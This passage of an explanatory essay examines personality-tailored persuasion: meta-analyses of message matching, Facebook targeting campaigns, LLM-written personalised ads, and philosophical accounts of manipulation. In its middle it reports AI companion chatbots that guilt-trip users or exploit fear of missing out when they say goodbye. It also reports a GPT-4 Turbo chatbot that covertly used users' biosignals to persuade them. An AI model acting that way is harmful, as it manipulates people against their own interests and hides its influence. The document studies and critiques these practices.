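The flossing team ran further studies with 67 students (Sherman, Mann and Updegraff, 2006, *Approach/Avoidance Motivation, Message Framing, and Health Behavior*) and 136 students (Updegraff, Sherman and colleagues, 2007, *The effects of message quality and congruency on perceptions*). In the larger study, they varied how convincing the articles were. Updegraff told UCSB, where Sherman worked, that matching helped only when the message was strong. He thinks people pay closer attention to a message that suits their disposition. If so, matching a loss frame to a loss-averse reader won't make a weak argument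 persuasive, because that reader is more likely to notice the weakness.

### What 702 experiments show on average

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pools much more evidence, from 702 experiments with about 206,000 people. The experiments matched messages to many kinds of motivation, including values and goals as well as regulatory focus and the BIS/BAS traits. The effects below are correlations between receiving a matched message and being persuaded.

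| Experiments | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.20 |
| Researchers created the motivation temporarily | 0.22 |
| Researchers measured people's motivation | 0.17 |
| Researchers inferred it from something else, such as group membership | 0.14 |
| Researchers matched a frame, such as gain or loss, to a characteristic of the person | 0.15 |

The last row is closest to what Marta's app does. With an effect of 0.15, a person who received the matched message would be more persuaded than a person who received the comparison message about 58 times in 100. If matching did nothing, it would be 50 times in 100. The app would do worse because it has to estimate the trait. If its estimates correlate at 0.4 with questionnaire scores and the effect shrinks in proportion, the effect falls from 0.15 to 0.06, and 58 times in 100 falls to about 53.

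Effects also vary widely around the average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect most new effects to fall between −0.38 and 0.66, so matching will sometimes backfire. Average effects were smaller for health messages than for consumer ones, and smaller when people saw messages repeatedly rather than once. Both differences suggest that matching would help less in an exercise app that sends a message every day. The researchers found little sign overall that journals had favoured positive results. However, in experiments that tested each of two messages on two types of people, many results only just reached statistical significance, which can be a sign of selective reporting.

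Much of the research on regulatory fit involves temporary motivation rather than traits. *Regulatory fit* (Grewal, Puccinelli and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier studies, including experiments that prime a person's focus, and examined whether the effect depends on where that focus comes from. An app can't prime Marta's focus by asking her to write about her hopes before every notification. The 30-day exercise trial, which used people's own daily focus, found no detectable matching effect.

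### The cost of a mismatch

A matched message can outperform a mismatched one because the match helps or because the mismatch does harm. In the 702 experiments, the advantage of matching was 0.30 when the comparison message conflicted with people's motivation, but only 0.17 when it was generic. Part of the apparent benefit of tailoring may therefore come from avoiding messages that put people off.

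Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, tested this with 1,101 Americans. In general, mismatched appeals did more harm than matched appeals did good. For example, appeals to conservative values put liberals off more than appeals to liberal values won them over. The experiment concerned political values, and people may react more strongly to a conflict over values than to a threat about losing a streak. But if loss frames work the same way, a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good, so by the formula in the previous section, an app should use a loss frame only when it is more than 50% sure that the user is loss averse.

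Some people seem to resist loss frames out of *reactance*, the irritation people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. *Self-image matters* (He, Calluso and colleagues) tested healthy-eating advertisements in three online experiments, with messages such as "Unhealthy eating may shorten your lifespan." Loss frames produced more reactance than gain frames in people with a weak promotion focus and in people who worry a lot about how others see them. These people liked the messages less and were less willing to receive more of them.

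Under regulatory fit theory, gain frames suit people with a strong promotion focus, but that doesn't mean a designer should send loss frames to everyone else. Someone with a weak promotion focus may also have a weak prevention focus, and in these experiments, people with a weak promotion focus were the ones who resisted.

Loss frames don't provoke resistance in everyone, however. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026) pooled 33 studies and found almost no average difference in reactance between gain and loss frames (r = −0.02, from 12 results). Controlling language had a clearer effect (0.20), so "You must run today" is more likely to annoy Marta than "Don't lose your streak". An average near zero is compatible with the findings of He and colleagues if some people resist loss frames and others don't mind or even prefer them.

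Loss frames can also make people feel slightly worse without making them resist. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* pooled data from 5,772 people and found that loss frames increase negative emotions by about 0.22 standard deviations. An app that tracks only clicks or purchases will miss this, and the revenue effect in the retailer's experiment may leave out customers who later stopped visiting the shop.

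### Fear of missing out, without a profile

A message can have a large effect without any tailoring. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty, ignoring the goodbye or appealing to the fear of missing out. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did. These replies came after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so the apps had little information about the user's personality. The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended their chatbots to reply this way.

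The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and sent it a goodbye. The chatbot's reply depended on the group:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Plea not to leave ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

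The last reply doesn't mention a loss, but it resembles a loss frame because a user who leaves will never hear the one more thing. De Freitas and colleagues define the tactic by the benefit it seems to offer, and their analysis suggests that it worked through curiosity, not enjoyment. In the conversations they read where people kept chatting after this reply, every person showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to say.

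The fear-of-missing-out reply increased time in the chat by about one standard deviation, while a matching effect of 0.15 corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison favors the companion apps' tactic, because a friendly goodbye ends a conversation while an unfinished sentence prompts an answer, and it is easier to get people to chat for a minute and a half than to buy something or go for a run. Even so, a company that wants to keep people in an app might gain more from sending everyone one well-timed line than from estimating each user's loss aversion.

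Users also seem to tolerate the fear-of-missing-out reply. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated the company behind it. They considered the fear-of-missing-out reply more manipulative than a neutral one, but were no more inclined to leave the app or criticise it to others. The pleading reply made them more inclined to do both. A company that tracks only complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to drop the fear-of-missing-out reply, which kept people longest.

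## Do messages matched to personality persuade more?

The fashion retailer's experiment concerned one narrow trait. The best-known experiments on tailored persuasion use the Big Five, and for several years the argument over them centred on three Facebook advertising campaigns.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of volunteers' Likes and questionnaire scores to find pages that were popular with people at one end of a trait. They treated people who liked "Stargate" as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts, based on that single Like.

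The first campaign sold beauty products to women, using advertisements written for introverts or extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app, using advertisements written for people low or high in openness. In both campaigns, some of each audience saw the matching advertisement and others saw the mismatched one. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Campaign | Audience | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
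|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Introverts | 16 | 8 |
| Beauty products | Extraverts | 14 | 11 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app | High openness | 478 | 537 |

Overall, people who saw a matching advertisement were 54% more likely to buy a beauty product and 31% more likely to install the app. The 54% increase amounts to only about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked on the beauty advertisements.

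Both percentages also compare the matched advertisement with the mismatched one. A company that knew nothing about people's personalities would instead find the advertisement that sells best and send it to everyone. If half of the audience for the beauty products were introverts, then by the figures in the table, sending everyone the introverted advertisement would produce about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, and tailoring would produce 15.1, an improvement of 11%. For the crossword app, sending everyone the low-openness advertisement would produce 746 installs, and tailoring only 717. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

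The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The company's usual advertisement began "Ready? FIRE!", and the researchers wrote a calmer one that began "Phew! Hard day?" The calmer version led 0.37% of people to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the usual one. But the campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the calmer version may simply have been a better advertisement. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this isn't the whole explanation.

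### Did Facebook show the ads to different people?

In 2018, Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. When an advertiser submits two ads for the same audience, Facebook's software predicts who will respond to each one and shows it to those people. Suppose that, among women who like "Stargate", the software shows the introverted ad to women in their forties and the extraverted one to students. If the older women have more money, the introverted ad will sell more, even if personality has nothing to do with it.

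*Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that such software can threaten field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain the original results. The beauty campaign gives this argument some support. Each advertisement did better with its intended audience, which couldn't be explained just by one advertisement reaching richer customers. The software would have had to find better customers for one advertisement among introverts and for the other among extraverts. It could still have done so if it optimised each combination of advertisement and audience separately.

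Delivery in the crossword campaign was far from an even random split. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. Different budgets could explain the gap, but these counts are no evidence that the two groups were alike.

Advertisers still have this problem. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) warns that the tests platforms offer for comparing advertisements don't support the same conclusions as randomised experiments. It advises advertisers to keep using these tests if they only want to predict which advertisement will perform best on the same platform with the same settings. Testing whether personality matters requires controlling who sees which message, as the fashion retailer did on its own website.

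### The first messages written by LLMs

Researchers can easily control which messages people see in an online survey, and LLMs made it easier to produce messages to test. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. The prompts were very short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." Participants saw this ad beside one for someone "reserved and quiet", said which was more effective, and filled in a Big Five questionnaire.

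In a study of 120 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extraverted advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations more. This difference was 0.29 in a repeat with 471 people. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, which were also smaller in the repeat, but agreeableness had none. When the advertisements were for sneakers instead of phones, only openness and extraversion had detectable effects (0.19 each).

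One of these experiments is close to what Marta's app does. The model wrote messages encouraging exercise, some for promotion-focused readers and some for prevention-focused ones. The matching effect was 0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.27). Like the 30-day exercise trial, the experiment found no clear effect but didn't rule out a useful one.

Showing two advertisements side by side draws attention to their style, which may exaggerate the effect of matching. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement. Matching still improved ratings (0.25), but it barely changed how much people said they would pay for the phone (0.04).

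Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political advertisements in four UK studies of 440 to 804 people each. Each person rated ten advertisements laid out like Facebook posts. Advertisements that ChatGPT had written to suit a person's level of openness were more persuasive than those that didn't suit it.

### Is a tailored message better than a good generic one?

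Two other political experiments from the same period found that targeting added little to a strong generic instruction, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political targeting with LLMs in 2024. Hackenburg and a larger team then compared several ways of making chatbots more persuasive in the 2025 study mentioned in the first section, which had about 77,000 participants.

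A 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues seems to contradict them. People debated political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. According to the summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about its opponent.

The results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. GPT-4 may have beaten human debaters partly because it argues well and partly because it used personal information. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, and Salvi's experiment included both conditions.

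Whether an LLM outperforms a human is also an unreliable measure of its persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied widely between studies.

### The same facts in a different style

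Tailoring may also fail because the model changes a message's content as well as its style. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination. In each pair, one message was for people high in openness or conscientiousness and the other was for people low in the same trait. Chinese participants compared each pair and then took a Big Five questionnaire.

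In the first study, with 189 people, matching worked for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, which was vaccination messages matched to conscientiousness. It may have failed for the smartwatch because the message for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" but said little about what it did. The message for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments. An open-minded reader might like the style of the first message and still see no reason to buy the watch.

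For the second study, with 219 new participants, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention. It could then describe mobile payment as a light touch at a café corner for one reader and as a convenient way to do everyday shopping for another. Matching effects now appeared in nearly every test, mostly between 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations. In a third study, with 210 people and five new topics, they appeared in 16 of 18 tests.

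This is plausible, and it gives designers something specific to try. But the researchers never randomly assigned people to messages with and without fixed content. The second study used new messages and new participants, with only one pair of messages for each combination, so some of the improvement could be luck. The one effect found in the first study fell from about 0.7 standard deviations to 0.45 or less in the second. Nearly all the participants were university-educated young adults, and they rated messages without having to buy anything or get vaccinated.

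### When everyone prefers the same style

The third study also measured which version people preferred on average, whatever their own personality.

| Topic | Style preferred on average | Strength of preference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Music festival | Extraverted | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Disaster relief donations | Agreeable | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Photography workshop | High openness | 0.31 to 0.35 |
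| Mystery boxes of collectable toys | Low conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Bottled water | None | below 0.20 |

Xu and colleagues call these preferences topic stereotypes. People expect a festival advertisement to be lively and an appeal for earthquake victims to be warm.

A strong preference of this kind can make tailoring counterproductive even when the matching effect is real. In the third study, the largest matching effect was a gap of 0.68 standard deviations between the upper and lower halves of a trait, so each half was at most about 0.34 from the overall average. The average preference for the extraverted festival message was at least 0.65, so even the more introverted half must have preferred it, by about 0.3 or more. An organiser who sent introverts the quiet version would be sending them the message they liked less.

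Tailoring improves on the best single message only if half the gap between the groups' preferences is larger than the average preference. The crossword campaign on Facebook seems not to have met this condition, because both audiences installed the app more often after seeing the low-openness advertisement. An experiment can therefore find a statistically significant matching effect and still support sending everyone the same message.

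### Donations and false profiles

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations of real money. Participants saw six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity, and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. For instance, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

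In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The LLM's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human-written posts were new, this time by ordinary Americans who had to persuade "someone like you" and could win a $10 prize. Better human tailoring might explain the different result, but the data don't show that tailoring helped human-written posts more.

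False profiles had a clearer effect on how people judged the LLM's posts. In the second experiment, readers rated its generic and tailored posts as about equally persuasive (4.94 and 4.93 out of 7), but rated posts tailored to a false profile lower, at 4.55. This fits the wider finding that mismatching a message reduces persuasion more than matching increases it. An LLM closely follows instructions about its audience, so errors in a profile are more likely to show in its posts. The experiments used demographic facts that participants supplied themselves, and a system that guesses personality will be wrong far more often.

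### Better advertisements without a profile

Experiments by Meguellati and colleagues suggest that tailoring may become less valuable as LLMs improve, because generic messages also get better. In their first study, originally published in 2024, 400 people rated phone advertisements that GPT-3.5 or humans had written for readers high in openness or neuroticism.

Readers high in openness rated the phone advertisement GPT-3.5 wrote for them 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated it 3.71. Readers high in neuroticism seemed slightly less willing to buy than other readers after seeing the advertisement written for neuroticism, though the difference could be chance. A message that dwells on a worried person's worries may put them off. However, each comparison is between different people reading the same advertisement. If open-minded people like new phones more, they would rate any phone advertisement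 higher, which would look like a matching effect.

When participants chose among all four advertisements, the two openness versions together received 58% of the choices, another sign that one style can suit a product better than another. The LLM's advertisements and the human ones were almost equally popular.

The second study used newer models and no information about the reader. The advertisements relied on expert endorsement, popularity, rational argument or scarcity, and 800 people each chose between an AI-made version and a human-made one. They chose the AI version 59.1% of the time. It did best with expert endorsement (63.0%) and had no clear advantage with scarcity (51.5%), the approach closest to a loss frame. The images differed as well as the words, so we can't attribute the preference to the writing alone. A company deciding whether to build personality profiles should still compare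 personality-matched ads with unpersonalized ads made with newer models, rather than with the generic copy of a few years ago.

### Hidden adaptation to heart rate and pupils

A chatbot can also adapt to how a person is reacting at that moment. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on topics like education and social media. In two of the conversations, software sent the model the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn. The model also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

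Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through. Before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four rounds of conversation, participants shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

These effects are much larger than the others in this section, and there were few participants, so they call for caution. It is also unclear how much the signals contributed, because the model received extra instructions along with them. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and that style may have been more convincing regardless of the person's heart rate. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the model had the instruction but no data, so the data did change its replies. But the model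 may not have read anyone's emotions correctly, and a good way to test this would be to send it another person's heart rate.

The experiment studied temporary states rather than lasting traits. A system could combine the two, for example by using Marta's profile to choose an argument and her pulse to decide when to present it, but this study didn't test that.

### Ratings, behaviour and guessed traits

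Most of these experiments asked people to rate how persuasive a message was. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate real influence, because the situation is hypothetical and people may give the answer they think is expected. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings for political messages, where the aim is to change an opinion and there may be no purchase to record. They cite a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions.

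That relationship is real but far from perfect, and ratings and behaviour diverged in both directions. Matching improved ratings of the iPhone advertisement but didn't raise the price people would pay. In the second donation experiment, tailored posts raised more money overall, although readers rated the LLM's tailored posts no higher than its generic ones. One participant in the headset study thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had started with a strong opinion and didn't change their mind. Ratings seem to measure whether people think a message is well made, which is only part of what determines whether they act on it.

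Experiments also tend to use better information than a company would have. The LLM studies of personality matching took people's trait scores from questionnaires. Using guessed traits shrinks the benefit, as it does with gain and loss frames. If we treat the effect of 0.29 for extraversion in the larger iPhone experiment as a correlation, an app that chose the advertisement from questionnaire scores would match people's leanings, relative to the average, about 59 times in 100. This would fall to about 54 with estimates from the probing chatbot described earlier, and to about 51 with estimates from an ordinary assistant's chats.

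The Facebook campaigns did use inferred traits, but they relied on a single Like. Matz and colleagues argued in 2017 that a person's full history of Likes would work better. But they had picked the Likes most strongly associated with each trait, so their audiences were more extreme on those traits than typical customers. They also pointed out that the meaning of a Like can change. Liking "Game of Thrones" may have suggested introversion when the series was new, but less so once everyone was watching it.

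### Do warnings protect people?

Telling people that a message was matched to their personality might make them more resistant to it. Carrella and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this with political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. A language model estimated from each advertisement's text how much it would appeal to people high or low in openness.

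In a pilot study, 565 people saw five advertisements aimed at their personality and five that weren't. For half of the participants, a pop-up before each targeted advertisement warned that it might be microtargeted. The warning made the targeted advertisements slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the three main studies that followed, the researchers treated a 5% reduction as the smallest that would matter. They concluded that targeted advertisements kept an advantage even when people had been warned.

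Other experiments support the same conclusion. In their 2024 study, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the iPhone advertisements, and told others that an AI had both written them and tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure detectably weakened the matching effect. But with roughly 157 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction.

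In the headset study, the advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 after participants learned about the sensing, but how far their opinions moved did not clearly change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings. One participant knew that the chatbot was using biosignals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them. People have the same difficulty when a label only identifies a message as targeted, because they don't know which part of the message to discount.

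In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), researchers tried to give people more useful information by asking them eight questions about extraversion and then telling them how they compared with 100 random people. Someone who knows that she is more extraverted than most has a better chance of noticing when an advertisement was written for extraverts. But the iPhone experiment suggests that people can know about the tailoring and still prefer the advertisement that suits them.

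Wei and colleagues recommend letting users turn the adaptation off without losing the service. To work properly, the switch has to remove both the personal data and the instructions to act on it. For Marta's app, that would mean deleting her trait estimates and any instruction to adapt to her personality from the model's prompt.

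## When tailoring becomes manipulation

Suppose three companies each estimate that Marta is loss averse, so each sends her a loss-framed message. Her exercise app sends "Don't lose your streak", a clothes shop sends "Don't lose your 20% discount", and a gambling site sends "Don't lose your free bet". All three messages are accurate and she can ignore any of them, but no company has told her about its estimate. Many people would object to the gambling site's message and hardly mind the exercise app's. It is hard to define manipulation in a way that includes the first but not the second.

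### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative. People know when someone is persuading or coercing them, so they can take that into account. Someone who doesn't notice an influence can't account for it, and she is no longer fully the author of her decision.

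Their examples involve someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who offer her martinis may lead her into a bad decision, but they aren't manipulating her, because they are tempting her openly. Other friends, who know she worries about her weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. These friends have manipulated her, even though she stays sober and agrees that this is the better choice.

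The makers of Marta's exercise app are much like the friends who post the articles. She wants to run and the message gets her to, but she doesn't know why it is worded as it is. She needn't understand the psychology behind it. Susser and colleagues point out that smokers can correctly guess why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning, even if they couldn't explain how it works. But they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings to drive smokers to drink. Marta can guess that the app's makers want her to run, but probably not that they have estimated how much she hates losing things and chosen their words accordingly.

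Susser and colleagues judged Cambridge Analytica's advertisements manipulative on similar grounds, since voters were unlikely to know that the firm had tailored the ads, or how. By this standard, all three of Marta's messages belong to a manipulative practice. Strictly speaking, manipulation has happened only if the influence worked, but a critic can call the practice manipulative without proving that the wording made Marta run.

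If the companies told her plainly what they were doing, none of them, not even the gambling site, would be manipulating her. On this account, a person who gives in to an open temptation has either acted on a bad reason or, if she truly couldn't resist, been coerced. The gambling site might still be doing something wrong, but for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) raises another difficulty, which is that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though their targets usually notice them. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence. That version has an odd result for Marta's messages, because the exercise company is the most likely of the three senders to have a hidden aim. Everyone knows that shops want sales and gambling sites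 want bets, but the exercise company might promote streaks mainly because daily visits bring in advertising money.

### Influence that falls short of reason

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree and doesn't think it has to be hidden. He applies this idea to loss frames. He thinks a government that tells people how much they will lose by not saving energy is probably not manipulating them, because they can still weigh the costs and benefits. He is more critical of banks that tried to get customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes by writing "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection".

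The two messages use the same device. Sunstein judges the banks by their self-interest and the harm to customers, although neither is part of his definition of manipulation. He uses both to decide when manipulation is acceptable. On welfare grounds, he considers a mildly manipulative message acceptable if its sender is benign and well informed, and unacceptable if the sender is malign or uninformed. The exercise app can pass this test, and the gambling site probably can't. The shop falls in between, since customers know that advertisements are meant to sell things and Sunstein expects competition to limit the damage in a market that works well.

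The condition that the sender be informed is harder to meet than it looks. Sunstein's concern about welfare comes from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people usually know better than outsiders what is good for them. A company's profile of Marta may well be wrong, and even a perfect λ wouldn't reveal that her knee hurts today.

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 theory describes all manipulation as inducing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement.

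On Noggle's view, the exercise app manipulates Marta if it gets her to run on an injured knee to protect her streak, but not if she has good reason to run and understands that the streak is only a number. The shop induces a mistake if she buys a coat she doesn't need because the discount already feels like hers. If she has resolved to stop gambling and the free bet draws her back, she is acting against her own judgement. Another philosopher, Massimo Renzo, is stricter and includes cases where people do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason, so even a healthy run could count if Marta takes it only to save the streak.

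Whether a loss-framed message is manipulative depends largely on whether loss aversion is itself a mistake. If Marta would mind losing €10 more than she would enjoy winning €10, a message about a possible loss gives her information she cares about. But gain and loss frames describe the same fact, so if the wording alone decides whether she acts, her choice doesn't reflect how much she values the streak. This is a good argument against relying on framing at all, including in cheerful messages about badges.

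### Nudges that keep adjusting

A *nudge*, as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define it, is a feature of the setting that predictably changes people's choices without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much. Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2016) is about nudges that software personalises and keeps updating. She compares a speed hump, which slows every driver, including ambulance drivers, with Google Maps. If a driver ignores the route it suggests, Google Maps works out a new one from live data about the car and the traffic.

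Marta's app works like Google Maps in this respect. When she swipes away the badges, it shows her the streak instead. It also sends data to the company, which can use them for other purposes, and adjusts her messages according to what works on other users. Yeung describes all three processes as parts of a hypernudge.

Yeung draws on two objections to ordinary nudges. The people behind a nudge may have illegitimate motives, which is the worry about the gambling site. And deliberately exploiting a weakness in people's reasoning is disrespectful even when the purpose is good, an objection that would also apply to the exercise app. She adds that one company can adjust the choices of millions of people at once, while each of them has almost no power over the company. She doesn't think notice and consent are an adequate answer.

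The experiments on trait-matched messages found mostly small or uncertain effects, which don't support Yeung's further claim that these techniques are extraordinarily powerful. Her argument about scale still holds, since a tiny effect on each person can add up across millions, and her worry about reusing the data doesn't depend on whether the messages work.

A contextual bandit could learn to send Marta loss frames without anyone having decided to exploit her. Susser and colleagues would have trouble calling this manipulation, because they hold that manipulation requires someone who means the influence to stay hidden. Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, instead defines it as influence by someone who disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. A company that rewards its software for clicks and never checks how the software gets them fits this description well.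 Klenk's definition is more useful here, because requiring intent would let a company avoid the charge by automating the decision.

### The case for tailoring

Good teachers and doctors adapt to people's temperaments. If one pupil gives up after criticism and another ignores anything gentler, a teacher who spoke to both in the same way would fail one of them. A doctor who recited the same statistics in the same tone to a terrified patient and a reckless one would treat neither well. We call this kind of adaptation tact, and we expect more of it from people who know us better.

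The exercise app can't avoid the issue by refusing to tailor, either, because it has to word its reminders somehow, and sending everyone a gain frame favours the people who respond to gains. Marta installed the app because she wants to exercise and knows she tends not to. If the streak gets her to exercise and the badge doesn't, a company that withholds the streak on principle fails to help her do what she wants. She can still ignore the message, and she loses nothing she values by receiving it.

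Some philosophers go further and deny that manipulation is usually bad. Sarah Buss argues that it is pervasive in human life and often benign, with courtship as her main example. Shlomo Cohen thinks social life depends on manipulation, such as using something other than reasons to calm an insecure person so that a conversation can go well. If they are right, critics who call the exercise app manipulative must also show what harm it does.

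The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story to answer the argument that framing is unavoidable. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car, where he can't help bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The story shows that a company is responsible for the frame it chooses, but not that choosing one is wrong. Jones's bump is wrong because it harms his rival. If he had instead leaned away from someone with a broken arm, nobody would complain. So the argument doesn't excuse all framing, but it does work for messages that are good for the person who receives them.

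The comparison with teachers also has a limit. A pupil can watch how the teacher treats other children, ask her why she said something and complain to the head teacher. The teacher has a duty to the pupil and earns nothing extra from his mistakes. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship. This standard is fairly lenient towards the shop, because Marta expects a sales pitch from it. A company that presents its exercise app as a coach has accepted a coach's obligations, and the defence applies only as long as the company meets them.

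### Goals, knowledge and agreement

A natural reply to the defence is that tailoring is acceptable when it serves the user's own goal, she knows about it, and she would agree to it on reflection. Tailoring can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and the conditions aren't equally useful.

Of the conditions, serving the user's own goal is the easiest for a company to claim and the hardest for Marta to check. She set the step target herself, but the company may measure success by how often she opens the app. If the app still warns her about her streak on a day when she should rest, the company is protecting its own figures. The setting isn't a perfect guide either. Marta may need a coat and welcome the discount reminder, and some people gamble small sums for fun and would be annoyed to miss a free bet. The friends who posted the articles about calories also served the drinker's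 own goal, but it seems reasonable for her to resent how they did it.

Marta might know only that the app personalises its messages, or also that it has estimated her loss aversion, or that it chose this particular message because of that estimate. Only the last would let her discount the message, and even then it may work, as the experiments with warnings about political advertisements suggest. Sunstein argues that openness is usually necessary but never enough. A cinema that announced subliminal advertising before the film would still be wronging its audience.

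Agreement is the most informative condition because a company can ask for it. The exercise app could write, "You seem to respond more to reminders about your streak than to badges. Shall we keep sending them?" If Marta says yes, she knows about the tailoring and has judged for herself whether it serves her goal. Sunstein sees no objection to manipulation that a person has really chosen. He gives the example of an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking.

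Letting companies guess whether Marta would agree would be risky, because they have an interest in concluding that she would. Sunstein recommends explicit consent where the guess could be wrong. A customer of the gambling site may click "yes" at midnight to something he would refuse the next morning, and the company profits when he does. For customers like him, consent should mean a decision they make in advance, at a calm moment, and can easily reverse.

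### Harms that don't depend on manipulation

Even if none of the companies ever sends Marta a tailored message, they may have done her some harm by estimating her loss aversion. She gave the exercise app her step data so that it could count her steps, and the company used the data to draw a conclusion about her character. It could later pass that conclusion to an insurer or a lender, and deleting the step data wouldn't remove the conclusion.

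If the conclusion is wrong, she may never find out. A mistaken reminder irritates her briefly, but a label such as "anxious" or "takes risks" could do more damage in a hiring system or a loan application, where the people who read it don't know that it came from three weeks of ignored notifications.

Tailoring also puts the heaviest burden on the people least able to bear it. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017. According to the newspaper, it described how the company could tell when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered tools to target people based on their emotions. The experiments with sales assistants showed a similar risk for people who are short of money, because a threatened loss is more serious for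 someone with no savings.

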